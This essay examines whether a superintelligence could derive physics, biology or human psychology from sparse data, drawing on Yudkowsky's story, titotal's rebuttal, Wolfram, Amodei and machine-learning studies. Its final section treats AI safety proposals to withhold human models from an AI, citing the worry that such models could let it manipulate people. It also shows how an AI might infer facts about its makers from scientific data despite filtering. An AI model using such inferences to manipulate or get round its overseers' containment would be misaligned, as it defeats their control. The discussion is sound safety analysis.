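The best-known case for a shortcut is Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, the average IQ is 140 by our standards, and potential Einsteins are a thousand times as common. The stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, spelling out a binary message to anyone watching from Earth. The message lasts about seven weeks and contains 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte.

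People notice that the bits form a grid in which neighbouring groups are usually similar, and guess that it is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Ten years later a second grid arrives. Some of the objects have moved, so physicists start to work out the laws of motion in the senders' universe. By the fifth grid, they can predict almost exactly what they will see. Millennia later, people realise that some of the objects are aliens trying to teach them the word "rock". By the time people have reasoned about how such slow-witted creatures could have evolved, guessed at their psychology, and persuaded them to provide internet access, about half an hour has passed for the aliens.

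Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the time it had seen three frames of a falling apple.

His standard of efficiency is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express. A hypothesis that takes $L$ bits to write down starts with a weight of about $2^{-L}$, so simpler ones count for more. Each observation rules out the hypotheses that predicted something else. On average, one bit of evidence can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so it takes roughly $L$ bits to single out a hypothesis of length $L$. Hutter guessed that the known laws of physics might take 16,000 bits, and a single webcam picture can contain far more than that. However, a hypothesis that predicts the picture must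 also describe the camera, the apple and everything else in view, which probably takes many more bits than the laws.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that Solomonoff induction needs infinite computing power. It is therefore a limit on how much anyone could learn from the evidence, and a real superintelligence might fall far short of it. Tweets quoted by Noahpinion compare increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because at some point there is little left to improve. Nobody knows how far human scientists are from that point.

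### What three frames of an apple contain

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). titotal accepts that a reasoner could learn a lot from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly, marks near its centre move further across the picture than marks near its edge, and some disappear on one side while others appear on the other. This is enough to guess that the apple is a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame would show that its speed is changing.

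But three frames provide only one measurement of acceleration. At 30 frames a second, a falling apple moves about 1.1 cm further in each interval than in the one before. Checking whether this difference stays the same requires a fourth frame.

The frames contain even less evidence for Newton's law of gravity, which says that all masses attract each other. Two apples dropped side by side fall in the same direction and do not visibly approach each other. If each has a mass of 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is

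$$F = \frac{Gm^2}{r^2} \approx 2.7\times10^{-12} \text{ newtons}$$

The gravitational attraction between the apples would move each one about a nanometre in ten seconds. The figure titotal gives is a tenth of that, apparently because of an error. A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times as hard as this attraction. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in the 1790s, but he needed balls of about 160 kg, a very sensitive balance and a case to keep out draughts.

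A webcam also couldn't show that gravity weakens with distance, because gravity's strength changes by only about 3 parts in 10 million over a fall of one metre. The differences between Newton's theory and Einstein's are also tiny. One of the best known is a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

Many simpler explanations fit the frames equally well. The ground might pull on everything with the same acceleration, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. The spaceship possibility slightly supports Yudkowsky's case, because Einstein began developing general relativity from the idea that someone in a small closed room cannot tell gravity from acceleration. A reasoner that had already explored the mathematics of curved spaces might well include Einstein's equations in its list of hypotheses, though Yudkowsky allows that they might not be at the top.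 But if the list is very long, having the right hypothesis on it isn't much use without observations that distinguish it from the others.

titotal demonstrates this with pictures of an apple and some grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics. The programs that made them contain neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so anyone who deduced general relativity from these pictures would have been wrong about how they arose.

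### Predicting without knowing the laws

Even with plenty of data, an AI can predict a system well without finding the laws that govern it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of neural network used in chatbots, on the paths of planets. It predicted those paths accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation.

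In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how much of the planet's past path the network received. Given a long stretch, it fitted an ellipse to the whole path, as Johannes Kepler had done, but given a short one, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces. These assumptions are fairly general, but the researchers already knew that they suited the answer. Newton's laws predict a planet's next position from its current position and velocity, without using its earlier history.

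A harder test is to give an AI only what physicists knew before a major discovery. AI Productivity describes how Michael Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text, then showed it the experimental results that led to quantum theory. According to Mentat, the model sometimes produced a correct idea, such as that light comes in disconnected pieces, but it also explained particles "in terms of steam engines and rivers". The model was tiny by today's standards, so this is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

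According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, the researcher Tom Zahavy thinks language models could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, but cannot invent such assumptions. After the mathematical proofs of 2026, it seems rash to say what AI cannot invent. There is already good evidence that AI can derive consequences from a theory. *When a Language Model Learns to Derive Gravity* describes how two physicists, Hell and Thiele, gave Claude a modified theory of gravity, algebra software and a worked example from a similar theory. Claude solved most of their test problems.

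### Can thought replace experiments?

Some people argue that because the known laws of physics fit on a postcard, a sufficiently intelligent reasoner should not need experiments in chemistry or biology. In their view, such experiments only save computation.

Calculation can replace some experiments. Physicists can calculate the energy needed to split a hydrogen molecule as accurately as they can measure it. But a biologist who sequences a dog's genome is finding out which of many possible histories happened, and the laws of physics don't contain that information.

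Saving computation can also determine whether we get an answer at all. A minimal bacterium divides in less than two hours in a dish, but simulating this atom by atom would take the fastest supercomputer about 300,000 years. A superintelligence would therefore have good reason to run some experiments, though it could choose them much better than people do and learn more from each one.

### Is computational complexity a barrier?

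The technologist Ramez Naam argued that AI would bring diminishing returns because many important problems, including chemistry and some kinds of protein folding, become much harder as they grow. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern replies that such arguments usually rely on the hardest cases, exact answers and a fixed amount of computing power, and that an intelligent agent can avoid all three.

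Finding the shortest route through many cities is NP-hard, yet researchers have found the exact answer for a problem with 85,900 cities. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, they came within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. An agent can also change the problem to make it easier. For example, a warehouse robot that is bad at recognising its surroundings can follow barcodes on the floor. Gwern repeats a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that we will predict stable processes and control unstable ones.

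Small advantages can add up too. Gwern compares the 2016 rating of the chess program Komodo with the highest rating that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, had reached by then, and calculates that Komodo would win about 94% of games between them. Its chance of winning a five-game match would be 99.8%.

These are strong arguments about what an AI could achieve in the world, but they apply less well to deriving human beings. A delivery company can accept a route 0.05% longer than the shortest one, whereas a single mutation can change the later course of evolution. An agent cannot interfere with past evolution to make it more predictable. And a reasoner that is slightly better than its rivals at calculating which species evolved might still get nearly all of them wrong.

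### Wolfram's tests of neural networks

Stephen Wolfram argues in the Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) that computational irreducibility will always stop AI from solving all of science. He expects every irreducible process to have "pockets of computational reducibility", features that take little work to predict, and he thinks AI could help find them.

He tested this on a cellular automaton that produces both simple and complicated patterns. He trained a neural network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples to predict the second half of each pattern from the first. It usually predicted the simple parts correctly, but got the complicated parts only vaguely right. More training helped, though the improvement seemed to be levelling off. Another network, trained on three bodies moving under gravity, predicted simple paths well but complicated ones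 badly.

These tests are weak evidence about whether shortcuts exist, although Wolfram counts the three-body result as evidence of irreducibility. Running the automaton's rule on a row of 64 cells for 64 steps takes 4,096 cell updates. A network with 800,000 parameters does far more arithmetic than that for one prediction, so it had enough computing power but failed to learn the rule exactly. A better learner might have found the rule and run it, predicting perfectly without a shortcut.

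Wolfram also suggests that neural networks predict protein structures well partly because people care mainly about a protein's general shape. This understates AlphaFold 2's accuracy, since its typical error along the main chain was less than the width of a carbon atom. His other suggestion, that such networks have found regularities nobody knew about, is more plausible.

### What else limits intelligence?

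Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), asks how much extra intelligence helps with a given task. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent AI:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
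- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, a huge increase in computing power extends predictions only slightly.
- **Constraints from people.** Clinical trials, for instance, have to follow the law.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing information takes energy.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing experiments on cells to replace slower ones on animals. He thinks more talented researchers could make major biological discoveries at least ten times as fast. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

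CRISPR also supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. If people overlooked something so useful for decades, a superintelligence could probably make many other discoveries from existing data, without a new experiment. But those discoveries would depend on what biologists had already observed. Amodei imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that still designs and runs experiments.

### Where has AI found shortcuts?

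AI has already solved several problems that many people thought were out of reach. Only some of its methods relied on measurements of the world.

| Problem | Why a shortcut seemed unlikely | What the AI relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Playing Go better than any human | About $10^{170}$ possible positions | The rules, and games against itself |
| Solving 3-SAT faster than the exponential time hypothesis allowed | Decades of failed attempts | Reasoning, and mathematics learned from people |
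| Finding the wavefunctions of small molecules | Exponentially many numbers to store | The Schrödinger equation |
| Predicting protein structures | An astronomical number of possible shapes | Measured structures and the sequences of living things |
| Forecasting the weather with far less computation | Turbulence and chaos | About 40 years of past weather |

AI can find surprising shortcuts by reasoning alone, but these successes are narrower than they may seem. AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, beats every human but has not worked out who would win with perfect play. OpenAI's new 3-SAT algorithm gives no practical speedup, and the networks that need only the Schrödinger equation typically handle just tens of electrons.

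In all three cases that needed no measurements, the AI also had a way to check its progress. It could see who had won a game, check each step of a proof, or compare the energies of two wavefunctions. A reasoner trying to derive life could check whether a simulated molecule copied itself, but not whether the resulting organisms resembled those on Earth.

### What would an AI taught only science know about people?

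Some AI safety researchers would like to build systems that know as little as possible about human minds, partly because they worry that an AI with a good model of people could use it to manipulate them. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant urged researchers to prioritise "approaches that work well in the absence of human models", as MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) reported.

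Teaching an AI only physics, chemistry and biology could keep it ignorant of human psychology only if nobody can derive psychology from physics and the AI receives nothing except the laws. Real scientific data also contain traces of the people who collected them.

In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) tested how strong these traces are in ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their effects on proteins. They trained a program to guess, from a molecule's structure alone, which of 1,815 prolific authors had published it. Its first guess was right 27% of the time, and its top five guesses included the right author 60% of the time. Guessing the most common authors would have put the right one in the top five 0.15% of the time.

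They then had a second program predict whether the molecule would affect a protein, given only the protein's name and the first program's guesses about the author. It scored 0.652, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar program given the molecule's structure scored 0.656. Blevins and Quigley conclude that a program can do well on such data by learning which chemists work on which proteins. The guesses about the author still contained a lot of information about structure, so the result does not prove that the program made no use of chemistry.

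Their first program learned from a list of authors, which an AI taught only science might not have. It could still notice that the molecules fall into groups that chemistry doesn't explain, and look for another cause. Easier clues include numbers written in base ten, the many results reported at about 25 °C and the air pressure at sea level, and drug databases full of molecules that act on human proteins. From these, a superintelligence might infer that intelligent organisms produced the data, and work out what temperatures they live at and which diseases they get.

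Yudkowsky's story is more relevant here than it is to deriving people from physics. His characters infer what the aliens are like from a message the aliens made, rather than calculating the aliens' evolution from the laws of another universe. An AI could learn about us in the same way from a large scientific dataset. Inferring that chemists exist is much easier than inferring what would persuade one, and nobody knows how far the AI would get.

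The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, suggests a much stricter filter in *Side channels input versus output*. He would give an AI only inputs that would be just as likely if octopus-like minds made of silicon compounds had built the AI in a universe with different physics. Games of Go that the AI plays against itself would qualify, and a simulation of randomly shaped objects moving according to Newton's laws might too. People invented the rules of Go, but the rules are too short to reveal much about their inventors.

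This filter would exclude almost all real chemistry and biology, and most of engineering. An AI meant to design better computer chips, for example, would need to know what existing factories can make, how current software works and what its users want. Each of these would also teach it something about people.
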